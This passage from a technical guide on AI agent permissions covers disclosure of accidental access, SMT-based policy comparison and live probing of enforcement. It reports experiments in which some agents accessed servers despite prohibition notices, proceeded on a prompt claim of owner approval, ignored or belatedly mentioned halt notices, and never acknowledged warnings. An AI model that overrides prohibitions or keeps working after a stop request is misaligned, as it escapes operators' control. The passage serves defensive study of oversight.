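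If the work needs the forbidden data, the agent should ask a specific question of the person entitled to decide. For example, the finance director can answer yes or no to "May I count the rows in payroll by department, for this month's headcount report?" A yes covers only that count for that month's report. While it waits, the agent can finish the sections that don't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it should deliver the report without the headcount section and say why the section is missing.

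Sometimes the agent will cross the line before it knows, as with the carelessly built sales view. The agent should stop using the salary data and disclose what happened straight away, because other agents may be running the same query. A useful disclosure would look like this:

```
What happened   A permitted query on sales_by_rep also returned salaries
Declaration     Manifest: "deny read payroll table"
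Query           SELECT * FROM sales_by_rep, as report-agent, 7 October, 09:14
Exposed         Names and salaries of 38 employees
Use             None; later queries name only the sales columns
Copies          This session's transcript and the harness log
```

The last line matters more for an agent than for a person, because the salaries can now be in two places that finance doesn't know about. The agent shouldn't delete those records itself, since investigators may need them, and it shouldn't repeat any of the salaries in the disclosure.

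### Agents that met a notice they could ignore

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents refrain from access that a server forbids but does not block. He proposes a standard notice, the Recuse Signal, that a server can show to anyone who logs in. The version in his main tests states that the machine is a production system and that automated access is prohibited, and asks any AI agent to disconnect and tell its operator. Munirathinam compares the notice, which an agent can ignore, to robots.txt, the file in which websites ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages.

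Each agent had working credentials and the harmless task of finding out how full a server's disk was. In the largest comparison, Munirathinam ran five models 20 times each with the notice. The percentages cover only runs in which the model registered the notice.

| Model | Runs in which it registered the notice | Withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% |
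| GPT-4o | 20 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 0% |

Without any notice, the five models completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice accounts for the withdrawals. Llama's lack of withdrawals is little evidence that it chose to defy the rule, because in 17 of its 20 runs it failed to do the task at all, producing garbled output and never engaging with the notice.

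The agents were responding to what the notice said, not just to its official look. When it asked them only to proceed slowly or to take note of a warning, none of the 176 runs that registered it ended in withdrawal. But the warning also asked agents to acknowledge it, and none did in 100 runs. An operator who relies on agents to pass such warnings along would have heard nothing. That is a bad sign for the reporting step, which depends on the agent mentioning something that didn't obstruct its work.

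In a smaller experiment, the prompt included a claim that the server's owner had authorised the check, while the server still displayed its prohibition. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs without this claim, but proceeded in four out of five with it. GPT-4o mini still withdrew in all five runs, and Claude Code still withdrew in both of its runs, treating the server's notice as more authoritative than a claim in its prompt.

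Munirathinam sees merit in both responses. He calls GPT-4o's choice arguably correct for an authorised operator, and he values Claude Code's caution because an attacker can also write "the owner has approved this". GPT-4o's choice seems better for a disk check, because the permission was specific, it came in the prompt, where operators normally give instructions, and a mistake would have done almost no harm. If the same sentence were used to permit access to a payroll table, the agent should check with the finance director first. There were too few runs to support a stronger conclusion. Four runs out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to over 99% (an exact 95% interval), and two out of two with anything from 16% up.

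The Claude Code runs also include a real case of an agent crossing a prohibition by accident. The login returned the notice together with the output of the agent's first command, so the agent had already run the disk check before it could read the prohibition. In all four of its runs with the notice, it then stopped, mentioned the notice and flagged the conflict. Munirathinam rightly counts these runs as withdrawals, since scoring by commands alone would have penalized the agent for breaking a rule it hadn't yet seen.

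The reporting agent is probably less likely to comply than these results suggest. The notice addressed AI agents directly, contained instructions for them, and appeared at the moment of access, whereas the payroll line is one of many in a long prompt. The task also gave the agents little reason to persist. The models tested are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The benchmark tau-bench is closer to the reporting agent's case. It puts a company's customer-service rules in the agent's prompt, but its tools enforce few of them, so an agent can often issue a forbidden refund by calling the refund tool. Its headline score measures whether the agent finished the task correctly, and an agent can fail by breaking a rule or by booking the wrong flight. To learn how often a model breaks unenforced prohibitions, an operator would have to go through the failed runs and count the broken rules.

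### Prohibitions that arrive during the work

Finance may also withdraw a permission while the agent is using it. Munirathinam tested something similar by giving an agent a notice to halt partway through a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 runs, and issued about two and a half more commands on average.

In half of those runs, the notice appeared in the output of a command, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it was a message in the conversation. The agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the job, often mentioning the request to stop only after they had written their summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the least compliant of the four models at login, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice appeared in command output. A model's compliance with a prohibition at the start of a task is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will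 stop partway through.

It is often sensible for an agent to ignore text in command output, because attackers plant instructions there, but it should treat a notice to stop differently from one that grants permission. Believing a false grant may lead the agent to leak the payroll, while believing a false halt delays the summary until a person sorts it out. An attacker could use false halts to stall an agent, so the agent should pass the notice to its operator and resume if the operator says it is false.

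Operators who need an agent to stop shouldn't rely on it to comply. Munirathinam also built a check into the harness that looks for the halt notice in every tool result and ends the session when it finds one. The check worked in all 120 runs across six models, as it had to, because it didn't depend on the model's decision. When he left the decision to the models on the same task, Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of their combined 100 runs.

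## Comparing a declaration with access policies by automated analysis

An agent finds a mismatch by running into it. An operator can often find one before the agent runs, because the declaration and the access policies (the rules that enforcement points apply) are both text that software can compare. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Translate the declaration into D, the set of requests it allows.
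2. Combine the policies of all the enforcement points into E, the set of requests that get through.
3. Search for a request in D but not in E. This is a refused permission.
4. Search for a request in E but not in D. This is access that the declaration doesn't allow, such as an unenforced prohibition.

Software compares D and E by writing each set as a formula. It can't list their members because a file name can be almost any string, so both sets are usually infinite.

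### Two searches on the reports folder

This example uses only the first line of the reporting agent's manifest and treats it as complete, so anything that line doesn't allow is forbidden. In it, the administrator who wrote the matching policy left off the end of the folder name, and a colleague later added a rule to protect finished reports.

```
Declaration   allow   read, write   names beginning "reports/"

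Policy        allow   read, write   names beginning "rep"
              deny    write         files tagged "final"
```

Three facts about a request matter here: the action a, the file name n, and whether the file has the tag "final", written f. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two sets are:

```
D  =  (a = read ∨ a = write)  ∧  n begins with "reports/"

E  =  (a = read ∨ a = write)  ∧  n begins with "rep"
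      ∧  ¬(a = write ∧ f)
```

The last line of E reflects a common convention that a deny rule overrides any allow rule. The two searches are then:

```
Refusal query   D ∧ ¬E     declared, but blocked
Gap query       E ∧ ¬D     let through, but not declared
```

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can compare a declaration with access policies. The solver looks for values that make a formula true. An ordinary satisfiability solver handles only true-or-false variables, and the "theories" add rules for other kinds of value. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2019) lists strings, dates and IP addresses among the values that solvers handle in access policies.

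The refusal query is easy to solve by hand. Every name that begins with "reports/" also begins with "rep", so the policy's allow rule covers everything in D. Only the deny rule can block a declared request, which means the action must be a write and the file must have the tag. The solver could return:

```
a = write    n = "reports/week-41.md"     f = true
```

For the gap query, the name has to begin with "rep" but not with "reports/". One answer is:

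```
a = read     n = "reputation/list.csv"    f = false
```

A real solver might well return something less readable, such as a file called just "rep". Either answer shows the administrator that the prefix is too short.

### Correcting the policy, and what a clean result proves

The solver has no information about authorisation, so it can't tell whether the declaration or the policy is wrong. Suppose the head of reporting says that the agent has no business outside reports/ and that nobody should alter a finished report. The policy then needs a longer prefix, and the manifest needs the exception for finished reports:

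```
Declaration   allow   read, write   names beginning "reports/"
              deny    write         files tagged "final"

Policy        allow   read, write   names beginning "reports/"
              deny    write         files tagged "final"
```

If she wanted the agent to correct finished reports, the administrator would delete the deny rule from the policy and leave the manifest alone.

If the administrator fixes the policy first, only a name that both begins with "reports/" and doesn't could satisfy the gap query, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that no such request exists for any file name. The refusal query will keep returning the write to a finished report until somebody updates the manifest.

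For safety, it is enough that E lies within D (E ⊆ D), because then the agent can't do anything the declaration doesn't allow. But a policy that denies every request also passes that test. For the agent to be useful, D must also lie within E, so that everything it has been told it may do works. An operator worried about leaks can run the gap query alone, while one whose agent's requests are often refused needs the refusal query.

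The company cares whether E lies within A, the set of authorised actions. E ⊆ D guarantees this only if D also lies within A. If the head of reporting freezes the folder in a meeting and nobody changes the manifest or the policy, neither query will reveal a problem, even though the agent can still write to the folder.

A solver can also give up and return "unknown". An operator should treat that as no result, and certainly not as a pass.

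### Building E from several layers

Since one open route is enough to make an action possible, the operator builds E by joining the enforcement points along each route with "and", and then joining the routes with "or". Suppose the reporting agent's file tool has to pass a harness rule H and an operating-system rule O, while a script started from the shell has to pass only O:

```
E  =  (H ∧ O)  ∨  O  =  O
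```

The formula omits the harness rule because the shell bypasses it. An operator who modelled only the file tool would use H ∧ O, and the gap query might then return no results even though the system has a large gap.

The effect of an incomplete model depends on what is missing. Leaving out a layer that only blocks access makes E too large. The gap query may then raise false alarms, but if it finds no excess access, that result is still correct. Leaving out a route makes E too small, so the query can miss excess access. An operator who only wants to rule out excess access can therefore skip a complicated set of deny rules, but has to find every route. The reverse is true for the refusal query, because leaving out a deny rule hides the refusals it causes.

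Joining separate answers with "and" and "or" can fail even within a single company's policies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two AWS accounts. A role called Ace, in account 111, requests read access to a storage bucket called Photo, in account 222. AWS checks a policy attached to the bucket and another attached to the role.

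| Bucket's policy | Role's policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allows Ace to read Photo | Denied |
| Allows account 111 | Allows Ace to read Photo | Allowed |

When each policy is checked separately for a request from Ace, the bucket's side gives Ace no permission in either row, because a policy that names account 111 doesn't name Ace. The role's policy gives permission in both rows. The separate answers are the same in both rows but AWS's decisions differ, so no way of combining those answers can be right for both.

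The missing fact is delegation, which in the second row means that the bucket's owner trusts account 111 and that account's administrator passes the access on to Ace. Barnett and colleagues' tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, accounts for this by checking the bucket's policy once for Ace and once for the account. It counts the request as allowed if the role's policy allows it, the bucket's policy allows it for either Ace or the account, and no policy explicitly denies it.

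The researchers tested their model against AWS's real authorisation engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two agreed every time. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's published documentation. It missed two edge cases, and AWS changed the documentation as a result. The documentation that customers relied on was therefore itself a slightly inaccurate declaration of the rules. The tests varied whether each policy allowed or denied a request, but not the many ways of writing such a policy. To handle those, the tool depends on Zelkova, an older and heavily tested tool.

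AWS uses the tool internally, with a median response time of 182 milliseconds. One team runs it before changing organisation-wide limits, to check that the change won't allow access that should be denied or block permissions that applications need. Another AWS service automatically sets up resources in customers' accounts, and first checks whether the customer's policies will let it finish. Someone about to deploy the reporting agent could use the same check.

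### Tools that compare whole policies

Researchers were using automated analysis to compare access policies long before AI agents. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) presented Margrave, which finds the requests that two versions of a policy treat differently. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018) described Zelkova in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer grew out of that work, and *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains the engine behind it. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced AWS's release of an analyser for Cedar, an open-source policy language. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies an SMT solver to AI agents, but for a purpose other than comparing policies.

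| Tool | Input | Question it answers | What the guarantee covers | Reported speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margrave | Two policies in XACML, a standard policy language | Which requests get a different decision? | All requests, for the part of XACML it supports | 2 ms to compare two versions of a real policy, after about 2 s to load one | Research tool with documentation still online |
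| Zelkova | Two AWS policies, or one policy and a built-in check | Is one policy more permissive than the other? | All requests to the policies supplied | 99% of questions within 160 ms | In use inside AWS services |
| IAM Access Analyzer | AWS policies | Who has access to a resource? | All access that the policy grants | Not stated | AWS service for customers |
| Cedar's analyser | Two sets of Cedar policies and a schema | Are they equivalent, or does one allow more? | All requests that fit the schema | Under 20 ms to build a query and 40 ms to solve it | Open source |
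| FAVA | A task description, a policy and an agent's proposed action | May this action run now? | Only what its model of the task contains | 0.845 ms per check, after 18.9 s of preparation | Research prototype |

These timings show that the analysis is fast enough to be practical, but they can't be used to rank the tools because they come from different machines and problems.

Margrave is useful to an operator who has no complete declaration to compare against. In an example from Fisler and colleagues, a university policy lets faculty assign grades, and a careless update gives teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave compared the two versions and listed eight kinds of request that only the new one allowed. Four involved official grades, which only faculty should assign. An administrator could spot the mistake from that list without having written down a rule about assistants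 and official grades.

Margrave compares two policies using decision diagrams rather than an SMT solver. A decision diagram is a kind of flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. Margrave builds one for each policy, then walks through both together and labels each endpoint with the pair of decisions, such as "denied before, permitted now".

*The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, by Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, describes a later version of Margrave that can combine the refusal and gap queries into one, which looks for requests that exactly one of the two policies permits. Margrave searches for example scenarios up to a maximum size, and it can usually work out a size large enough to settle the question. When it can't, it uses a limit set by the user, or six objects if the user sets none, and a result of "no more solutions" then covers only scenarios up to that size.

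The 2018 version of Zelkova reported how two policies compared but didn't give an example of a request they treated differently. For the original reports policy, it would have returned "incomparable", since the manifest and the policy each allowed something the other didn't. The administrator would still have had to find `reputation/list.csv` without its help. Backes and colleagues listed example requests as future work.

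They also show how to check a single prohibition without translating the whole declaration. The operator writes a policy that allows everything except the forbidden action, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy stays within it. For payroll, the limit would be:

```
allow   every action   everything except the payroll table
deny    read           payroll table
```

Any request that breaks this limit must be an attempt to reach payroll, because the limit allows everything else. Zelkova reads only AWS policies, so this would work only if AWS policies control access to the payroll table. AWS offers a similar check, called Check Access Not Granted, in IAM Access Analyzer, which can also check whether a policy makes a resource public.

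Such checks can catch errors a careful reader would miss. In one of Backes and colleagues' examples, an administrator wants a message queue to accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". One version of the condition requires the source to be "mytopic". Another adds the prefix `ForAllValues`, which applies that requirement only if the request includes a source. A request without a source then passes, so anybody can write to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks the first version as closed and the second as open to the world.

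The wildcards in AWS policies make some of these questions hard in theory. Two of Zelkova's solvers couldn't determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, so AWS added its own solver for such patterns. Zelkova runs all three at once and uses the first answer.

### A harmless-looking rewrite in Cedar

Cedar's designers chose its features partly so that software could analyse its policies. AWS demonstrates the analyser on a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets users view photos they own, and also any public PNG or JPEG file. To make it easier to read, a developer splits it into three rules:

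```
allow   owners           their own photos
allow   everybody        PNG and JPEG files
deny    everybody        private photos
```

The analyser shows that the new rules are less permissive than the old ones, although they look equivalent. The deny rule overrides the first allow rule, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The developer can fix this by moving the privacy condition into the second rule. Running the analyser again then shows that the old and new policies allow exactly the same requests.

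If this were the reporting agent's policy, the manifest would still give the owner access, but the policy would deny the agent permission by mistake.

Cedar's guarantee is unusually strong. An error in translating a policy into a formula could make an analyser's proof worthless, so AWS wrote the translator in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving things about them. AWS claims that if the analyser finds that a policy has a property, the property holds for every request (soundness), and that if it finds a violation, there is a real request that causes it (completeness).

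Torlak (2026) explains in *SymCert* that completeness took extra work because a solver's solution can describe an impossible situation. In her example, the policy covers courses on a learning platform, and the solver's solution includes a course category that contains itself. SymCert repairs such solutions and turns them into requests that could occur. The proofs also revealed subtle bugs in the translator during development.

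Torlak wrote proofs for models of five analyses that an AWS service uses. The service's developers test their production code against those models with random inputs. The proofs don't cover the solver, so users still have to trust it. When she ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications, it found possible mistakes in the policies of three.

The latest documentation for Cedar's command-line tool lists a command called Implies, which verifies that one set of policies allows nothing beyond another. An operator would test safety by checking whether the enforced policy allows only what is declared, and usefulness by swapping the two policies to check whether everything declared is allowed.

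For the reporting agent, though, somebody would first have to write both in Cedar. Its effective permissions depend on a harness settings file, operating-system permissions, a database login and perhaps a cloud policy, and no tool in the table can read all of these. An operator can analyse the cloud policy with AWS's tools and the rest by hand, or write formulas for every layer and give them directly to a solver.

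That is a lot of work, and not everybody thinks it is worthwhile. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for checking AWS policies. The speakers had built a simplified version themselves because some customers couldn't use Zelkova directly. They have a point about short policies, since anybody who reads the reports policy slowly will notice the prefix. But most people would miss the mistakes in the queue and photo examples, which are also short. Where a tool already exists, running it takes a fraction of a second. The objection is strongest for layers that no tool covers, because somebody would have to build and test a model before learning anything.

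### FAVA and written instructions for agents

FAVA derives a set of permissions from the task description, then checks each action the agent proposes before letting it run. It doesn't compare a declaration with existing access policies.

A language model reads the task and lists the data, tools, destinations and conditions involved. Ordinary code turns the list into a graph of where data can flow. When the agent proposes an action, an SMT solver checks whether it would break a rule, such as one against sending secret data over the network. A gateway then allows or blocks the action, and FAVA records the outcome in the graph.

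FAVA in effect turns the declaration into an enforcement point. If the language model extracts the rules from the declaration correctly and every action goes through the gateway, the agent can't exceed its declared permissions. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantee begins only after the extraction, so the solver will enforce the wrong rules if the model misinterprets the declaration.

Their results suggest that extraction is the weak part. FAVA made the correct decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases, which sounds good until one looks at the harmless actions. In the two largest groups of cases, OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, only 72 of the 576 actions were harmless, and FAVA blocked 69 of them. A program that blocked everything would have done as well or better:

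| Group | Cases | FAVA | Blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentSafety | 359 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| OctoBench | 217 | 90.8% | 92.6% |

FAVA made no mistakes on the other 225 cases, but the benchmark supplied evidence labels for 190 of them, so those cases hardly tested extraction. Many of the false blocks were by design, because FAVA blocks an action when the risk seems sensitive or unclear, even if the solver finds no violation. This protects E ⊆ D but makes FAVA much less useful.

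Some errors came from misreading. In one case the agent had to write an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse and blocked it. In another, the language model missed a project's testing requirements, so the solver had no rule to apply and let the action through.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public projects. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests, and more than 40% had nested conditions. Such rules also affect the comparison of D and E, because a request made up of an action, a file name and a tag can't express "after the tests have passed". The operator has to add whether the tests have passed to the request, as FAVA does, and the system has to record this reliably. Otherwise the formula will either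 allow every commit or forbid them all.

### Simulating one request at a time

The usual alternative is a simulator, which takes one request and shows whether the policy would allow it. Suppose the administrator tries three requests on the original reports policy. Writing `reports/draft.md` succeeds, reading `reports/week-40.md` succeeds, and reading `payroll.csv` fails. All three results match the manifest, so the tests reveal neither mistake.

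Testing reveals the gap only if the test names include one like `reputation/list.csv`. If the names consist of random lower-case letters, one in 17,576 begins with "rep", so a thousand tests would have only about a 6% chance of hitting the gap. The solver finds it by working from the formula, which contains the prefix. Somebody must also know what each simulated result should have been, which Fisler and colleagues count as another weakness of testing.

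But a simulator that runs the real decision software has the advantage of not depending on anyone's model of that software, so it can be used to check the gap query's results. After the query returns a read of `reputation/list.csv`, the administrator can put that request into the simulator. If the simulator denies it, the formula for E is wrong, and any clean result from the same formula is suspect too.

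### Mistakes that the comparison can't find

Some declarations, such as the rule against blaming individual salespeople for a bad quarter, can't be translated into a set of requests. Others can, but only after someone decides what they mean, including what it means that the manifest doesn't mention archive/. Nelson and colleagues similarly warn their users that a request the policy doesn't permit isn't necessarily denied. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that checks derived from written rules are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction. A solver can't test this because its input doesn't include the original sentence.

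A finance director who wrote a declaration can check its translation more easily from examples than from the formula. An analyst can show her a few requests that the translation allows and a few that it forbids, and ask whether she agrees. A solver can supply requests near the boundary, such as a query that returns the number of staff in payroll but no salaries.

Formulas about names also miss symbolic links. If `reports/staff.csv` is a link to the payroll data, D and E both include reading it, so neither query will find a difference unless the model includes each link's target.

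Lastly, the analysis covers what the policies allow, which matches what the system allows only if the system enforces them. Analysing the chat restrictions in Amazon Quick would have found nothing wrong, because the settings were correct but the server did not enforce them. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption for FAVA, whose guarantee requires every action with security consequences to pass through the gateway. To find an enforcement point that does not apply its policy, an operator has to test the running system or examine records of what it did.

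## Testing live enforcement and reading the logs

An operator can test a running system with probes. A probe is a deliberate, harmless attempt at an action, made to learn whether an enforcement point blocks it. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every declared permission and prohibition.
2. Choose a harmless probe for each one.
3. Run the probes under the agent's own identity, outside its tasks.
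4. Record each result as allowed, denied or unclear.
5. Repeat the probes after every change.

### Choosing and running the probes

The reporting agent's two manifest lines need at least four probes:

| Declaration | Probe | Result that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Allow write, reports/ | Save `reports/probe.txt` | Allowed |
| Allow read, reports/ | Open a test file that an administrator has put there | Allowed |
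| Deny read, payroll table | Ask the query tool for the salary of a made-up employee | Denied |
| Deny read, payroll table | Run the same query from a shell script | Denied |

A probe of a prohibition must be harmless even if it succeeds, so an administrator first adds a made-up employee to the table. A query that requests no rows would be safer, and the database would normally still check whether the login can open the table. But that query can't test whether finance has restricted the login to certain rows, because it would succeed despite such a restriction.

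A script should submit the probes to the harness as tool calls. If the operator instead asks the model to query payroll, the model may refuse because its prompt forbids it, and the operator may record "denied" for a query that never reached the database.

The script should also use the agent's account, credentials and machine, because a check made from another account can be wrong. In one task in Boundary-Bench, a benchmark that tests coding agents under security restrictions, agents had to build the database program SQLite. The grading program searched for it only where the administrator account would find it, and all 36 runs under the strictest restrictions failed that check. When Davidovich and colleagues changed the grading program to also search the agent's own folder, 29 of the 36 passed.

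### Boundary-Bench's checks before each run

Boundary-Bench offers a good model for this procedure. It uses a fresh sandbox for each run and runs a set of probes there before the agent starts. Some probes attempt forbidden operations. Others try to get around the restrictions, for example by starting one shell inside another or contacting a website by its IP address. The rest attempt permitted operations to confirm that they still work.

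Without the third group, a broken system can look secure. If the reporting agent's database password has expired, its payroll query will fail and the prohibition will seem to be in force. A successful sales query through the same login rules out an expired password as the cause. Each test of a prohibition should therefore include a permitted request that takes the same route.

If a required probe fails, Davidovich and colleagues discard the attempt and start again in a new sandbox, so that a faulty sandbox doesn't count against the agent. A company has a more direct reason to cancel a run, since the agent could read payroll during it. The company can be more lenient about a failed permission and hold back only the jobs that need it.

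The researchers also remove the probes' files and check that they are gone before the agent begins. A company should do the same, since a probe that succeeds in writing to a forbidden folder changes that folder.

### Unclear results and repeat tests

The operator should record a timeout or a refused connection as unclear, not as a pass, and repeat the test later.

The probes should be repeated after changes such as a new manifest, an update to the harness or a tool server, a new credential or an edited access policy. The operator may not hear about every change, so the probes should also run on a schedule. *Automated IAM policy simulator testing* (2025), from the software consultancy Scott Logic, describes a project whose permissions came partly from shared templates, so a change could alter access without anybody intending it. The team automated its checks to catch both deliberate and accidental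 changes.

Probes are worth keeping after the flaws they test for are fixed. Claude Code had a second flaw involving symbolic links four months after its developers fixed the first, and a probe written for the first might have exposed the second.

### Permission queries and dry runs

Some actions, such as paying a supplier, can't be tried harmlessly. For these, many systems offer a permission query, which returns whether an account may take an action, or a dry run, which runs a request through the system's checks without carrying it out.

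Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, has both. Suppose the reporting agent runs on Kubernetes under an account called `report-agent`, and finance keeps the payroll database's password in its own area of the system, as a stored item called a secret. An administrator can check the agent's access with this command:

```
kubectl auth can-i get secrets --namespace finance \
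    --as system:serviceaccount:reports:report-agent
```

The command returns "yes" or "no". The second line checks the agent's account, and the administrator needs permission to impersonate that account, according to Kubernetes' *kubectl auth can-i*. The query doesn't confirm that the agent runs under that account, so the operator should check that separately.

A "no" doesn't prove that the password is out of reach. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, `get`, `list` and `watch` requests can all return a secret's full contents, so the administrator has to check all three. Even if all three checks return "no", an agent that can start programs in the finance area may be able to start one with the secret attached.

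A "yes" from `can-i` can also be wrong, because the command checks only the authorisation layer. A request to create or change something must also pass admission control, a later set of checks that can depend on the request's details.

A dry run includes those later checks, because Kubernetes takes the request through every usual stage and stops before saving the result. But some admission checks call outside programs, which may have side effects. Under the design in *KEP-576*, Kubernetes rejects a dry run if one of those programs hasn't registered support for it. The operator should record the resulting "400: Bad Request" error as inconclusive, because the real request might succeed.

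When Kubernetes relies on an outside service for authorisation decisions, it caches approvals for five minutes and refusals for 30 seconds by default. A test run straight after a permission change may therefore return the old decision, whether it queries the permission or attempts the action.

The responses behind these queries can also be neither a yes nor a no. Red Hat's *Chapter 9. Authorization APIs* documents a format in which "allowed" and "denied" can both be false, meaning the authoriser made no decision. Kubernetes denies a request if none of its authorisers makes a decision. But if the response comes from only one of several authorisers, the result is unclear, because another may still allow the request.

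AWS's policy simulator evaluates access policies without sending a request to any service. The operator has to supply most of the request details that the policies check, such as the caller's IP address, and a wrong value can change the result. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* lists several kinds of policy and configuration for which the simulated result may differ from the live one, and recommends checking against the live system afterwards.

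*boto3 and the AWS CLI fail to simulate an ELB policy*, a post on AWS's question-and-answer site, describes a difference between simulated and live results. The simulator denied an action on a load balancer that the same policy allowed in live use. This is only one report, and the cause may lie in how the users set up the simulation. When testing a prohibition, though, a false "denied" is more dangerous than a false "allowed", because the operator would record an action as blocked when it is still allowed.

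Google Cloud has a similar query, `testIamPermissions`, which takes a list of permissions and returns the ones the caller holds. *Test permissions for custom user interfaces* explains that Google intends it for applications that need to know what to display to each user. In the reference for one of its cloud services, Google warns against using it for authorisation checks because it may "fail open" without warning, meaning it could report access the caller doesn't have. The query also returns an empty list if the resource doesn't exist, so a misspelt resource name looks like a successful block.

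Queries and dry runs are still useful for actions too risky to attempt and for checking many permissions quickly. The operator should mark these results as predictions and follow up with a real probe wherever a harmless one exists.

### Results for 200 operations

Suppose the operator of a larger agent probes 200 operations and gets these results, which are illustrative:

| | Allowed by the system | Blocked by the system | Total |
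|---|---|---|---|
| Declared allowed | 150 | 12 | 162 |
| Declared forbidden | 8 | 30 | 38 |

The declaration matches the system's behaviour for 180 of the 200 operations (90%). The system blocks 12 of the 162 operations declared as permitted (7.4%) and allows 8 of the 38 declared as prohibited (21%).

The 90% looks reassuring only because permissions outnumber prohibitions by about four to one. A system that blocked nothing would still match the declaration for 162 operations, or 81%. The operator could also raise the figure to 95% by testing another 200 permitted operations that all worked, while the same eight prohibitions remained unenforced.

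The operator should therefore report the two failure rates separately and list the operations behind them, because one unenforced prohibition may expose every salary in the company while another exposes only the canteen menu. Someone with the authority must also decide, for each of the 20 mismatches, whether the declaration or the enforcement is wrong.

Unclear results need their own column. If 6 of the 30 blocked prohibitions had timed out instead, between 8 and 14 prohibitions would be open, or 21% to 37% of the total. Leaving out the six would give 25% and hide the uncertainty.

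### The rule of three

The operator can test all 38 prohibitions, but can't test every file in an archive of 100,000 payslips. A random sample can put an upper limit on how many files fail the test. If a proportion p of the files would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen probes all pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05      so      p  ≈  3 / n
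```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 probes and no failures, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If 1% of the files were open, 300 random probes would all pass only 4.9% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Thirty clean probes give a limit of about 10%, and about 3,000 give a limit of 0.1%.

The rule works only if the operator chooses the probes at random from everything the claim covers. Three hundred files from one folder show little about the other folders. An administrator who picks files by hand tends to choose the ones they had in mind when writing the permission rule, which are the most likely to pass. Running the same ten probes 30 times also does not give a sample of 300.

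A low rate can still mean a lot of exposed files, since one per cent of 100,000 payslips is 1,000. Random probes are also likely to miss a rare gap that an automated comparison of the policies would find.

After a failure, the rule no longer applies. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. For a serious prohibition, the new limit hardly matters, because the operator has found an open payslip and needs to know why it was open.

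### What logs can show

Probes test the system at chosen moments, while logs record what happens during the agent's real work. By matching log entries to the manifest, the operator can look for three patterns:

- Repeated denials of a declared permission suggest that it no longer works, or that somebody has withdrawn it.
- A success on a forbidden action shows that the prohibition isn't enforced, and that the agent has crossed it, perhaps by accident.
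- A permission that never appears may be one the agent doesn't need.

This requires a log that records the account, action, resource and outcome. A log of failures alone can't show the second pattern. The harness's log also won't include a query that a shell script sent directly to the database, so the database's own log is the better source for payroll.

Retries can make the number of denials misleading. Under Boundary-Bench's strictest restrictions, Davidovich and colleagues counted 5,800 blocked actions. Of these, 5,250 were network requests, and an estimated 62% of those requests were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same run. Yet denials of administrator privileges occurred in 60 tasks, while network denials occurred in 55.

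An operator who sorts the log by number of denials may spend the day on one program that retries automatically. The number of different jobs a block affects is a better measure. For the reporting agent, one denial every Monday for ten weeks is a stronger sign of a broken permission than 40 denials within a minute.

The same denial can also appear twice, once in the log of the software that blocked it and once as an error message in the agent's transcript. Davidovich and colleagues kept the two kinds of evidence separate and counted such pairs once. They also excluded more than a third of their run records from the counts because the stored transcripts were incomplete. A denial found in an incomplete record is still evidence that one happened, but finding none doesn't rule one out.

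### Prohibitions that the agent never tests

Suppose the reporting agent's declared permissions prohibit payroll queries, and the agent complies all year. The database log will contain no payroll queries from it, whether or not the database would block them. A clean log therefore doesn't prove that anything enforces the prohibition.

The rule of three gives the same answer. In the formula, n is the number of attempts at the forbidden action, which is zero here no matter how many thousands of sales queries the log contains. A denied payroll query would at least have shown that the control worked once, on that route.

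In Boundary-Bench, no agent triggered a denial under the strictest restrictions in 14 of the 88 tasks with usable records, although the probes had confirmed that the restrictions were active. Davidovich and colleagues note that an agent that anticipates a restriction and never tests it leaves no evidence in the log. A log without denials can come from working controls, as it did in their sandboxes, or from an unprotected payroll table.

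An obedient agent can therefore keep a gap hidden for years. None of the eight open prohibitions in the 200-operation example would appear in its logs. Unless a probe finds the gap first, the operator may discover it only after switching to a less careful model, or after an attacker plants an instruction that the agent follows.

A refused permission can also disappear from the logs. If the agent saves a note that it can't write to reports/, it may stop trying. The denials will then stop and the problem will seem fixed, but a weekly probe would still fail.

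### Reports of unused access

Some tools compare what an account may do with what it has done. AWS has several, along with CloudTrail, its log of requests to AWS services:

| AWS tool | What it reports | Does it show whether an attempt succeeded? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
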